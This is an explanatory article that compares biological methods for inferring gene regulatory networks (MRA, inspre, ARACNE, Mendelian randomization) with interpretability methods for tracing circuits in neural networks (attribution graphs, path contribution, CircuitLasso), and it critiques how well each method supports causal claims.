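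They advise averaging repeated measurements before solving the equations, and found little benefit in more complicated regression. Borg and colleagues attribute that result to fitting each repeat separately, so they instead treat every repeat as an extra equation in a single regression and then drop the weakest connections. Their method worked on simulated networks of up to 1,000 nodes, while the standard calculation had trouble with 10 nodes.

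Failures of insulation are harder to notice. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* (Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues, 2019) discusses an experiment with purified proteins in which MEK activated ERK but ERK could not activate MEK. When the experimenters varied the amount of ERK, MRA indicated that ERK activated MEK. When they instead varied a protein that deactivates ERK, MRA indicated that ERK inhibited MEK.

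MEK has to bind to ERK to activate it, so adding ERK immediately ties up more MEK, and a perturbation meant for one module affects both. The inhibition is real in a sense, because inactive ERK keeps MEK occupied, but the activation is an artefact. Lill and colleagues show how to correct for this by also measuring the bound pairs. Without those measurements, a biologist would have no sign of the error.

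### A network of 788 genes

Inverse sparse regression (inspre) adapts the same formula to Perturb-seq data. Brown, Morris and colleagues described it in the 2023 preprint *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, and Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues published the final version in 2025 as *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*.

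With hundreds of genes, the measured matrix $\hat{R}$ is noisy and may have no inverse at all. The method therefore looks for a matrix $U$ that is close to $\hat{R}$ and has an inverse $V$ with few large entries. It minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| W \circ (\hat{R} - U) \big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} |V_{ij}| \qquad \text{subject to } VU = I.$$

The first term measures the distance between $U$ and the data, weighted by $W$ so that uncertain measurements count less. The second is the lasso penalty, applied to the inverse instead of to the effects. Each missing connection corresponds to a zero in the inverse, so the penalty favours networks with few connections, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer connections.

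Brown and colleagues applied inspre to Replogle and colleagues' K562 data. They kept 788 genes for which the knockdown worked well and enough cells were available. Of the 620,156 possible total effects of one gene on another, 131,155 (21%) were statistically significant. The network inspre built has 10,423 connections, or 1.7% of those possible, so there were about 13 significant total effects for every direct connection.

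The total effect of one gene on another mostly passed through many paths at once. The shortest path accounted for a median of only 11% of the total effect. For 4,183 gene pairs, it accounted for more than 100% because other paths partly cancelled its effect.

"Direct" here means direct relative to the other 787 genes. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, so many of the 10,423 connections probably pass through genes outside the network, like the false arrow from A to C. The method needs a perturbation of every gene it includes, so it can't use measurements of unperturbed genes to identify these indirect connections. Inspre can handle feedback loops, but Brown and colleagues fitted this network under a constraint that approximately rules them out, because the calculation converged better that way. The network is therefore weak evidence about feedback in K562 cells.

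A single best network also doesn't show how uncertain each connection is. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) starts from the same kind of matrix but gives each connection a probability, and applies the method to 521 genes.

### Direct effects in a forward pass

Interpretability researchers can hold B constant, which biologists can't. In path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, the researcher changes A's output only where a chosen later component receives it. Every other component keeps its original output. In the chain from A to B to C, C would not change if it received the changed value of A while B stayed the same, so its direct dependence on A is 0. This takes one extra run of the model and no perturbation of B or C.

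Automatic differentiation, the procedure that computes derivatives when developers train a network, does the same for small changes and for many components at once. It applies the chain rule backwards from a chosen quantity to compute that quantity's derivative with respect to every earlier activation. To exclude indirect paths, the researcher adds a stop-gradient, which treats a component's output as a constant. In the chain, a stop-gradient at B reduces the derivative of C with respect to A from 0.4 to 0.

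Transformers also lack the feedback loops that complicate the problem in cells. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises B by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in B lowers A by 0.4%. A perturbation that would raise A by 1% without feedback then lowers A by 0.2% through B, and that drop raises A by 0.04% through B, and so on. A settles at $1/(1 + 0.2) \approx 0.83\%$ and B at 0.42%. Measurements taken after the system has settled can't isolate the first step.

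In a forward pass, later layers can't affect earlier ones, so every effect runs through a finite number of steps and then stops. Researchers therefore don't need to assume that the network has reached a steady state. When a model generates text, each new token feeds into later computation but can't change what the model has already computed. If researchers treat the same attention head at two token positions as two separate nodes, the graph has no loops.

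### How attribution graphs compute connections

The obstacle that MRA was designed to overcome is therefore mostly absent from language models. Finding units worth connecting is harder, because neurons are polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method used in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses features instead of neurons and computes the direct effects between them on one prompt at a time.

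They first train a transcoder, a wide, sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it replaces the layer's computation. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts.

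To study a single prompt, researchers add the transcoders' errors back as fixed corrections, called error nodes. They also freeze each head's attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors at their values on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

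With these parts frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from the source to the target, with stop-gradients on all the MLPs. This form applies to transcoders that write to a single layer, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses for Gemma-3-4b, a model that handles images and text. With cross-layer transcoders, the weight is a sum of such terms, one for each layer the source writes to.

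For example, if a source with activation 2 writes the direction $(1, 0.5)$, the target reads $(0.6, -0.4)$, and the residual stream carries the signal unchanged, then the weight is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ and the edge is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold.

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths to the output, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features for outputting the word's first letter.

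To find out which features matter most, Ameisen and colleagues go in the opposite direction from MRA, from direct effects to total influence. If $A$ is now the matrix of edges, then $A^2$ contains all the two-step paths, $A^3$ all the three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

In the chain of three genes, the 0.4 effect of gene A on gene C appears in $A^2$. In practice, all edges are first made positive and rescaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. $B$ therefore measures how much influence passes between two features, including influence that cancels out, so it is not a total effect in the biologist's sense.

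### Testing the graphs by perturbation

The error correction guarantees that the output matches the original model's, but the mechanism may still differ. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated features in the original model and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. They also perturbed the original and the corrected model in the same way. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so single steps in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

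Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attends to a particular token. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for this prompt shows that "Sally" in the text leads to "Sally" in the output, but it omits the interesting part, which is why the head attended to that token.

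According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers at five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to the image generator FLUX.1, replacing all 32 of the MLPs it studied with transcoders, without any error correction. The resulting images were qualitatively the same. This is a demanding test of the output, but similar images don't prove that the model with transcoders produces them by the same steps as the original.

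### Scoring whole paths

An attribution graph gives each edge a value, but a behaviour usually depends on long paths that may cancel one another. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, assign a value to each complete path from input to output. They move the input gradually from a baseline $x'$, such as a blank image, to the real input $x$. At each point they multiply the derivatives along the path, and then they average the products. For a path through neurons $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_L$, where $z_0$ is one coordinate of the input and $z_L$ is the output,

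$$C = (x - x') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_L}{\partial z_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_0}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The values of all the paths add up exactly to the change in output, and the value of any neuron or circuit is the sum over its paths.

Their toy model computes $d = a + b - c$, where $c = ab$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 1. The table compares each path's value with the effect of patching that path to a baseline of zero in the full model.

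| Path | Path Contribution | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ directly to $d$ | +1 | +1 |
| $a$ through $c$ | −1 | −2 |
| $b$ directly to $d$ | +2 | +2 |
| $b$ through $c$ | −1 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 |

Patching counts the product $ab$ twice, because removing either input to $c$ removes the whole product. Path Contribution splits the product evenly between the two inputs, and in this example its result matches the Shapley value.

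It therefore shares a weakness of the Shapley value. The two paths from $a$ add up to 0, even though setting $a$ to zero doubles the output from 1 to 2. The 0 is an average of two cases, since $a$ adds 1 when $b$ is absent and subtracts 1 when $b$ is present. The separate path values show this conflict, which a single score for $a$ would hide.

A 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer and 784 inputs has about $10^{28}$ paths, too many to list. Liu and colleagues find the strongest without listing the rest. For each partial path, they calculate an upper limit on the value of any path that begins that way, and they always extend the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's value exceeds every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. The search ran on a laptop for a network of that size.

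In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they examined a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but hardly affected the score for "3". The neuron had strong positive and negative paths to that score, which almost cancelled out. Ablation alone could not have distinguished it from a neuron with only weak paths.

The formula for a single path is equivalent to one that other researchers published in 2020. The fast search and the guarantee that values add up at every level are new. The demonstrations use image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so it is still unclear how well the search would work on a large language model.

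### Where inversion could still help

MRA could still be useful for systems that researchers can perturb but not differentiate. One possible example is a group of AI agents that repeatedly answer one another's messages and run on models whose developers don't release the weights. A researcher could alter one agent's instructions and measure how the other agents' behaviour had changed once it settled. But the responses would be noisy and might never settle, and MRA would require the agents to affect one another through quantities that the researcher could measure.

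If a network with loops is differentiable, its derivatives for a single step give the direct effects without inversion. Inversion adds something only if the researcher wants connections that also reproduce the responses to large perturbations.

There seems to be little work of this kind on neural networks. The closest example is probably *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (2026), in which Lorch, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to model how genes regulate one another over time. The network's variables form feedback loops and settle into steady states, but its equations are too complicated to read. So they perturbed the network and looked for a simple linear system that would respond the same way.

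For each perturbation $q$, they recorded the initial push $v_q$ away from the control state and the steady state $\ell_q$ that the system eventually reached. In a linear system with its control state at zero, the rate of change is $Ax + c_q$, where $A$ holds the direct effects and $c_q$ is the perturbation. The initial push is then $c_q$, and at the steady state $A\ell_q + c_q = 0$, so $v_q = -A\ell_q$. Collecting the pushes in a matrix $V$ and the steady states in a matrix $L$ gives

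$$\hat{A} = -V L^{+},$$

where $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

This resembles MRA but is less restrictive because the initial pushes are known. A perturbation can act on several genes, and its targets can be unknown. Lorch and colleagues can compute the initial pushes from their network, but a biologist has no access to them in a real cell. On simulated systems, the method reliably recovered the true connections. Lorch and colleagues warn that the version they use in practice shrinks some effects towards zero, so a small value is not evidence that a connection is absent.

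Their network is a model of cells, and the connections they recover are between genes. Applying inversion to features inside a language model would raise an insulation problem, because the directions of different features usually overlap. Pushing the activations along one direction also changes the readings of other features in the same layer, much as adding ERK tied up MEK. Measuring one connection at a time avoids some of these difficulties. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) pushes an attention head's output both ways along two directions and records how a later head's output changes. This gives a map from one head to the other without inverting a matrix of total effects.

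### Missing features

The false arrow from A to C appeared because the biologist had not measured B. Interpretability researchers can measure every neuron, but a graph of features contains only the features their dictionary has learned. If B is missing from the dictionary, the graph omits it, even though its effects are somewhere in the recorded activations.

The consequences depend on how the researcher computes the connections. The table shows the results of four methods on the same chain, where A's true direct effect on C is 0 and its total effect is 0.4.

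| Method | Direct effect of A on C | Total effect of A on C |
|---|---|---|
| MRA with B measured | 0 | 0.4 |
| MRA with B hidden | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attribution graph with B in an error node | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution graph with B's work absorbed into A | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the third case, the stop-gradients correctly prevent a false arrow from A to C. But B's output becomes part of an error node, which has edges to later features and none from earlier ones. The graph therefore shows an unexplained input to C and omits A's influence. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

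The fourth case can occur with cross-layer transcoders, because a feature that writes to many layers can replace later features. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with ordinary transcoders, they found a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read and breaks fewer chains, but it can show a direct connection where the model takes several steps.

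Biologists usually can't tell how much is missing from a network, but the edges from error nodes show how much of each feature's input is unexplained. Researchers can also check the graph against an ablation. If ablating A in the original model lowers C by 0.4 and the paths in the graph predict no change, the graph is missing a route from A to C. That route may run through an attention pattern that the graph treats as fixed, so the mismatch doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

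## Inferring connections without intervening

Most of the methods so far require the researcher to change something in the network, which biologists often can't do. They can't knock down genes in the brain of a living patient, and many kinds of cell don't survive long enough in a dish for a screen. But measurements of undisturbed cells exist for almost every human tissue, and biologists use natural differences in gene expression between people and between cells to infer which genes are connected.

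### Four ways to build a network from expression data

The simplest method is a co-expression network. The biologist calculates the correlation between every pair of genes and connects the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold. A popular variant, WGCNA, keeps every pair but raises the absolute correlation to a power, so weak connections almost vanish. With a power of 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.0007. Clusters of strongly connected genes often share a function, but the connections have no direction and many are indirect.

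ARACNE, which Margolin and colleagues published in 2006, tries to remove the indirect ones. It replaces correlation with mutual information, which measures how much one gene's expression reveals about another's, even if the relationship is not a straight line:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If A affects C only through B, then A and C can't share more information than A and B do, or than B and C do. ARACNE therefore looks at every set of three genes that are all connected to one another and removes the weakest of the three connections. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and 0.7 between B and C, so the correlation between A and C is 0.56. For normally distributed expression, the mutual information is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.51, 0.34 and 0.19 respectively, so ARACNE correctly removes the connection from A to C. But if A also had a weak direct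 effect on C, ARACNE could remove a real connection.

GENIE3, from Huynh-Thu and colleagues in 2010, trains several hundred regression trees for each gene to predict its expression from the expression of the others. A tree splits the cells into groups, such as those where gene A's expression is above some level and those where it is below. The score for an arrow from A to B is the amount by which splits on A reduce the variation in B. Trees can represent a gene that responds only when two regulators are both active, which a correlation would miss. The scores from A to B and from B to A usually differ, but the difference shows only which gene better predicts the other. Biologists often allow only known regulators as predictors, so the direction comes from prior knowledge.

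Structure learning considers the whole graph at once. It usually assumes a directed acyclic graph (DAG), whose arrows never form a loop. Each DAG implies a pattern of correlations. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but not among cells with the same level of B. The reversed chain implies the same pattern, and so does a graph in which B affects both A and C. Only A → B ← C differs, because A and C are uncorrelated overall but correlated among cells with the same level of B. Even unlimited data may therefore fit several graphs equally well.

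There are also about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ DAGs with just ten genes, far too many to check. Newer methods give every possible arrow a weight $W_{ij}$ and adjust all the weights together, with a penalty that is zero only if the graph has no loops:

$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W \circ W}\big) - n,$$

where $n$ is the number of genes and $W \circ W$ contains the squared weights. For two genes with weights $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions, the penalty is $2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if one of the two arrows is missing. Real cells do have feedback loops, so the assumption behind the penalty is often false.

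An unmeasured gene that raises both A and B can cause all four methods to infer a false connection between them. Benchmarks such as CausalBench therefore check inferred networks against real perturbations.

### Inherited variants as natural experiments

Mendelian randomization can avoid this kind of confounding without an experiment. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) describes it as a natural experiment that uses the random shuffling of genes when the body makes eggs and sperm. Suppose a genetic variant raises the expression of gene A. Who inherits it is largely random, much like the assignment of patients in a drug trial. If the people who inherit it also have higher expression of gene B, A probably affects B.

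In statistical terms, the variant is an instrumental variable. It must change A, be unrelated to any confounder of A and B, and affect B only through A. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) points out that only the first condition is statistically testable, so researchers have to argue for the other two from what they know about the subject.

If each copy of the variant changes A by $\beta_A$ and B by $\beta_B$ on average, the estimated effect of A on B is the ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$. In this made-up example, $Z$ is the number of copies a person has (0, 1 or 2) and $U$ is a hidden confounder:

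$$A = 10 + 0.4Z + U + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = 5 + 0.5A + U + \varepsilon_B.$$

The confounder $U$ and both noise terms each have a variance of 1, and half of all copies in the population are the variant. The true effect of A on B is 0.5. Fitting a line to B against A gives a slope of 0.98, because $U$ raises both A and B. But each copy of the variant raises A by 0.4 and B by 0.2, and the ratio of these recovers the true effect, $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. $U$ does not bias this ratio because its average is the same in people with zero, one or two copies.

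If the variant also raises B directly by 0.1 per copy, the third condition fails. The variant's effect on B becomes 0.3, and the estimate rises to 0.75. The error is larger for variants with weak effects on A. If each copy raised A by only 0.1, the estimate would be $0.15/0.1 = 1.5$, three times the true effect.

When there are several variants, researchers usually predict A from them and then regress B on the predicted values. *Mendelian randomization and causal networks for systematic analysis of omics* (Yazdani, 2020) extends the approach to networks of many molecules, using variants from across the genome as instruments.

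### Why interpretability researchers don't need instruments

A researcher who can set A's activation directly has a perfect instrument. The intervention certainly changes A, the researcher chooses A's value independently of any confounder, and the intervention affects everything else only through A. In the example, raising A by 1 would raise B by 0.5, so the researcher could measure the effect directly, without dividing one estimate by another.

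Researchers also know the possible causes in advance. As McGrath and colleagues write, a neural network's compute graph is its causal graph. Any confounder of two components must then be in the input or an earlier activation, and researchers can record both.

The third condition can still fail for features with overlapping directions, because intervening on one also changes the other, just as one genetic variant can affect two genes. Mendelian randomization wouldn't solve this, since it requires an instrument that affects the outcome only through the chosen feature.

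No published work seems to apply Mendelian randomization to the internal parts of a neural network. The closest is probably *OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026), which builds instrumental variables into a new kind of transformer. The model processes a sequence in which each state depends on the previous one, while a hidden confounder affects them all. Luo uses the state from $k$ steps earlier as the instrument. This instrument isn't quite valid, because the confounder persists over time, but the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to $\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the confounder's correlation from one step to the next. With $\rho = 0.5$, this factor is 0.25 at two steps and 0.016 at six. However, going further back also weakens the instrument, which makes the estimates noisier.

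OrthoFormer addresses confounding in the data a model learns from. It does not identify what the parts of an existing model do, and Luo tested it only on simulated sequences.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers should state their assumptions, just as economists who use an instrument have to state why they believe its conditions hold. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the omission is.

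### Networks from recorded activations

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a model, but observing it takes less compute. They can record every activation in one run, while ablating each component separately requires a run for each.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. The lasso penalty removes weak connections. The order of the layers determines the direction of every arrow, so the method doesn't have to choose between a chain and its reverse, which a biologist would have to do. On 16 small networks with known circuits and on the Mary-and-John task, CircuitLasso recovered circuits about as accurately as leading intervention-based methods, and faster.

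Layer order doesn't remove confounding, however. Yin and colleagues apply the method to sparse autoencoder features and fit each pair of layers separately. If a feature in layer 1 activates one feature in layer 3 and another in layer 7, the regression from layer 3 to layer 7 can produce an arrow between the two later features even if neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the result as a map of dependencies, not of causal effects.

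In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use something very close to a co-expression network. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts such as a question about the capital of China. They connected features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt, then removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate connected groups.

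A correlation above 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems here, because two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. So the researchers tested the groups by ablating them, and typically only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect on the output. When they then ablated the group for one country and amplified the group for another, the model gave the answer for the second country 96% of the time on average.

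The method worked less well for verbs. Swapping one verb for another succeeded 48% of the time, and switching the task to giving a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never succeeded. In this study, co-activation was useful for finding candidates, but the evidence that they had causal effects came from the interventions.

### A concept graph for GPT-2 Medium

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, applied structure learning to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the activations at layer 12, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they learned a DAG over the 64 most frequently active features, which they call concepts. They fitted a matrix $W$ such that $C \approx CW$, where $C$ contains the concepts' activations, using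 the loop penalty given earlier. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

To evaluate the graphs, the researchers calculated how much removing a concept changes the concepts its arrows point to. Their Causal Fidelity Score compares this effect for 20 selected concepts and 20 random ones, and a score of 1 means the effects are equal.

| Method | Concepts selected | Average score |
|---|---|---|
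| Causal Concept Graph | Those with the most outgoing arrows | 5.654 |
| Baseline inspired by ROME, a model-editing method | Those whose activations vary most | 3.382 |
| Sparse autoencoder alone | Those with the largest activations | 2.479 |
| Random | Chosen at random | 1.032 |

These scores don't show that the arrows are right, because the researchers removed the concepts from the fitted equation, not from GPT-2. In the equation, setting concept $i$ to zero changes the prediction for concept $j$ by exactly $c_i W_{ij}$ (concept $i$'s activation times the arrow's weight), so a false arrow with a large weight scores as well as a true one.

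The comparison with random concepts also inflates the score. Many of the random concepts have no outgoing arrows and so no measurable effect. For these, the formula divides by a tiny constant and caps the ratio at 10. Suppose 4 of the 20 random concepts have no outgoing arrows, and the selected concepts have exactly the same effects as the other 16. The score would be $(4 \times 10 + 16 \times 1)/20 = 2.8$, although the selected concepts are no more influential than any random concept with an outgoing arrow. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing random concepts only from those with outgoing arrows.

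A more basic objection is that all the concepts come from the same layer. Activations in a transformer affect only later layers, so the true graph of effects between these concepts has no arrows. The correlations must come from the text, earlier layers or overlap between the features' directions. A graph over several layers would avoid this problem, and the researchers could test that graph by ablating features in GPT-2 itself.

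*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) also warns that a graph built after training an autoencoder may not show reliable relations between features. Its method instead learns the graph and the features together. In a toy model with a known graph, the method recovered that graph exactly.

### When co-activation and causation seem to agree

Two results appear to conflict on how much co-activation can reveal. One comes from the earlier Geneformer screen of features with clear biological labels, described in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov ablated 120 features and recorded which later features changed. Between 91% and 95% of these causal targets were also on a separate list of features that tend to be active together with features in an earlier layer. He concluded that each method validates the other.

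But the co-activation lists contain nearly every feature. Each layer has 4,608 features, so we can calculate how many targets would be on each list by chance.

| Layers | Share of all features on the list | Share of causal targets on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

A random set of features would have overlapped almost as much. The two analyses also shared no source features, so Kendiukhov could not check whether any particular connection appeared in both. The overlap is therefore very little evidence that co-activation finds causal connections.

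The other result concerns researchers' common practice of choosing features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then steering or ablating them to try to change it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such observations do not, in general, determine what the intervention will do.

Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the model's output equals the second. The first feature correlates perfectly with the output, but steering it doesn't change the output. If the output equalled the first feature instead, steering that feature would change the output. The observations would be the same in both cases, so no score calculated from them can distinguish the two models.

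The general proof relies on the fact that ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions. If an intervention pushes the activations in a new direction, another model could give the same output on every ordinary prompt but respond to the push by any amount, positive or negative. This limitation matters less if the prompts are diverse enough to vary the activations in the relevant direction. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group had at most eleven prompts, so the activations varied in at most ten independent directions, and almost all of a typical steering push lay outside them.

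Interpretability researchers can get the missing information from the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in a feature's activation. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with predictions from a regression on activations in four models. For ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used activations only at the last token. It predicted no effect for features that were active only earlier, and the researchers counted this as wrong. The gradients became inaccurate for most features when the researchers increased each feature to five times its maximum observed activation.

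The two results would be compatible even if Kendiukhov's overlap had been well above chance. The proof only shows that features that are active together aren't guaranteed to affect each other, and they may still often do so in practice. A list of targets also doesn't show the size or direction of each effect. A better test would use the same source features for both methods and compare individual connections, allowing for the overlap expected by chance.

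### Attention and co-expression

The similar models Geneformer and scGPT process genes as tokens, and some researchers have used their attention weights to infer gene regulatory networks. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this approach on 280 of the gene knockdowns by Replogle and colleagues in K562 cells. If attention reflects regulation, it should be strong between a gene and the other genes that respond to that gene's knockdown.

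Attention in layer 13 of Geneformer predicted the responding genes with an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for simple correlations between the genes' expression levels. Attention was therefore no more useful than co-expression for predicting these genes, although the two scores could still rank different genes highly.

Much simpler predictors did better. The variance of a gene's expression gave an AUC of 0.881, even though it ignores which gene was knocked down. Some genes apparently respond to many different disturbances. Three such properties of individual genes together gave 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In another human cell line, RPE1, attention again added almost nothing to these properties, but it clearly beat correlation (0.748 to 0.658), so "attention captures co-expression" is not quite right as a general description. The more consistent finding is that attention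 adds no useful information about these responses beyond simple properties of each gene.

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known pairs of regulators and targets, then ablated the highest-ranked ones.

| Heads ablated | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Only ablating the random heads changed the score significantly. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones, but the result may simply reflect which layer he measured. The intact model's score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If he also measured the ablated models at layer 13, removing heads from later layers could not have changed the score. The known pairs matched attention best in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come after layer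 13, while the random heads would be spread across all 18 layers. This would also explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. The comparison with simple gene properties is therefore much stronger evidence than the head ablations.

The feature ablations in Geneformer and scGPT also suggest that the models learned little about regulation. Kendiukhov used the resulting connections to predict how real cells would respond to knockdowns. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the predicted sizes correlated at only 0.038 with the real ones. Ablation can show which features affect which others inside a model, but if the model learned mainly co-expression, those connections will be poor evidence of causation in the cell.

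## Testing the methods where the answer is known

An inferred network can be wrong even if it looks plausible and fits its data closely. Nobody knows the complete regulatory network of a human cell or the complete mechanism of a large language model, so researchers can't check their results against a full answer. But they can test their methods on systems that people built or simulated, where they already know how the parts work together.

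### A radio and a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) follows a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

The biologists collect many identical working radios and remove one component at a time. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long extendable object, evidently the antenna. Another finds that the radio works without it but needs a graphite object instead. Someone then discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. Both findings are correct, but which part matters depends on the switch's setting, which nobody had recorded. The approach can identify a burnt-out part, but not several parts that are slightly out of tune, because these look normal and have normal connections. Lazebnik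 concludes that biologists need quantitative descriptions like an engineer's circuit diagram. The story is satire, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran experiments of this kind on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. At most 385 transistors therefore mattered for some games but not others, and some of these mattered for only one game.

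If removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. But each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. Donkey Kong may be the only tested program that uses a particular instruction while starting up. Removing a transistor that the instruction needs would also stop any untested program that uses the same instruction, so the label would be wrong even though the experimental result was correct. Names such as "name mover" carry the same risk, because an attention head may do other things on text outside the task it was named for.

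Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can approximate this with narrow sets of prompts, but they then learn little about what else a component does.

Recordings from the chip were misleading too. Jonas and Kording show five examples of transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five was directly involved in setting it. They also tried Granger causality, which checks whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder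 that work independently.

The chip is a poor test of how well methods handle redundancy. About 44% of its transistors are essential for all three games, whereas most yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell.

### Checking a method by its predictions

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained neural networks would be a better testing ground for neuroscience methods because they have more in common with brains. Lindsay proposes such tests but does not report results. Lindsay also counts our ignorance of how these networks work as an advantage, because someone who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and hand-built examples contain only mechanisms people have already thought of.

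Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether its findings correctly predict the results of new experiments. Suppose a network recognizes handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise components should improve recognition. Lindsay proposes four grades: no interpretable result, a vague intuition, a clear prediction, and a prediction that an experiment confirms. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and publish failures too.

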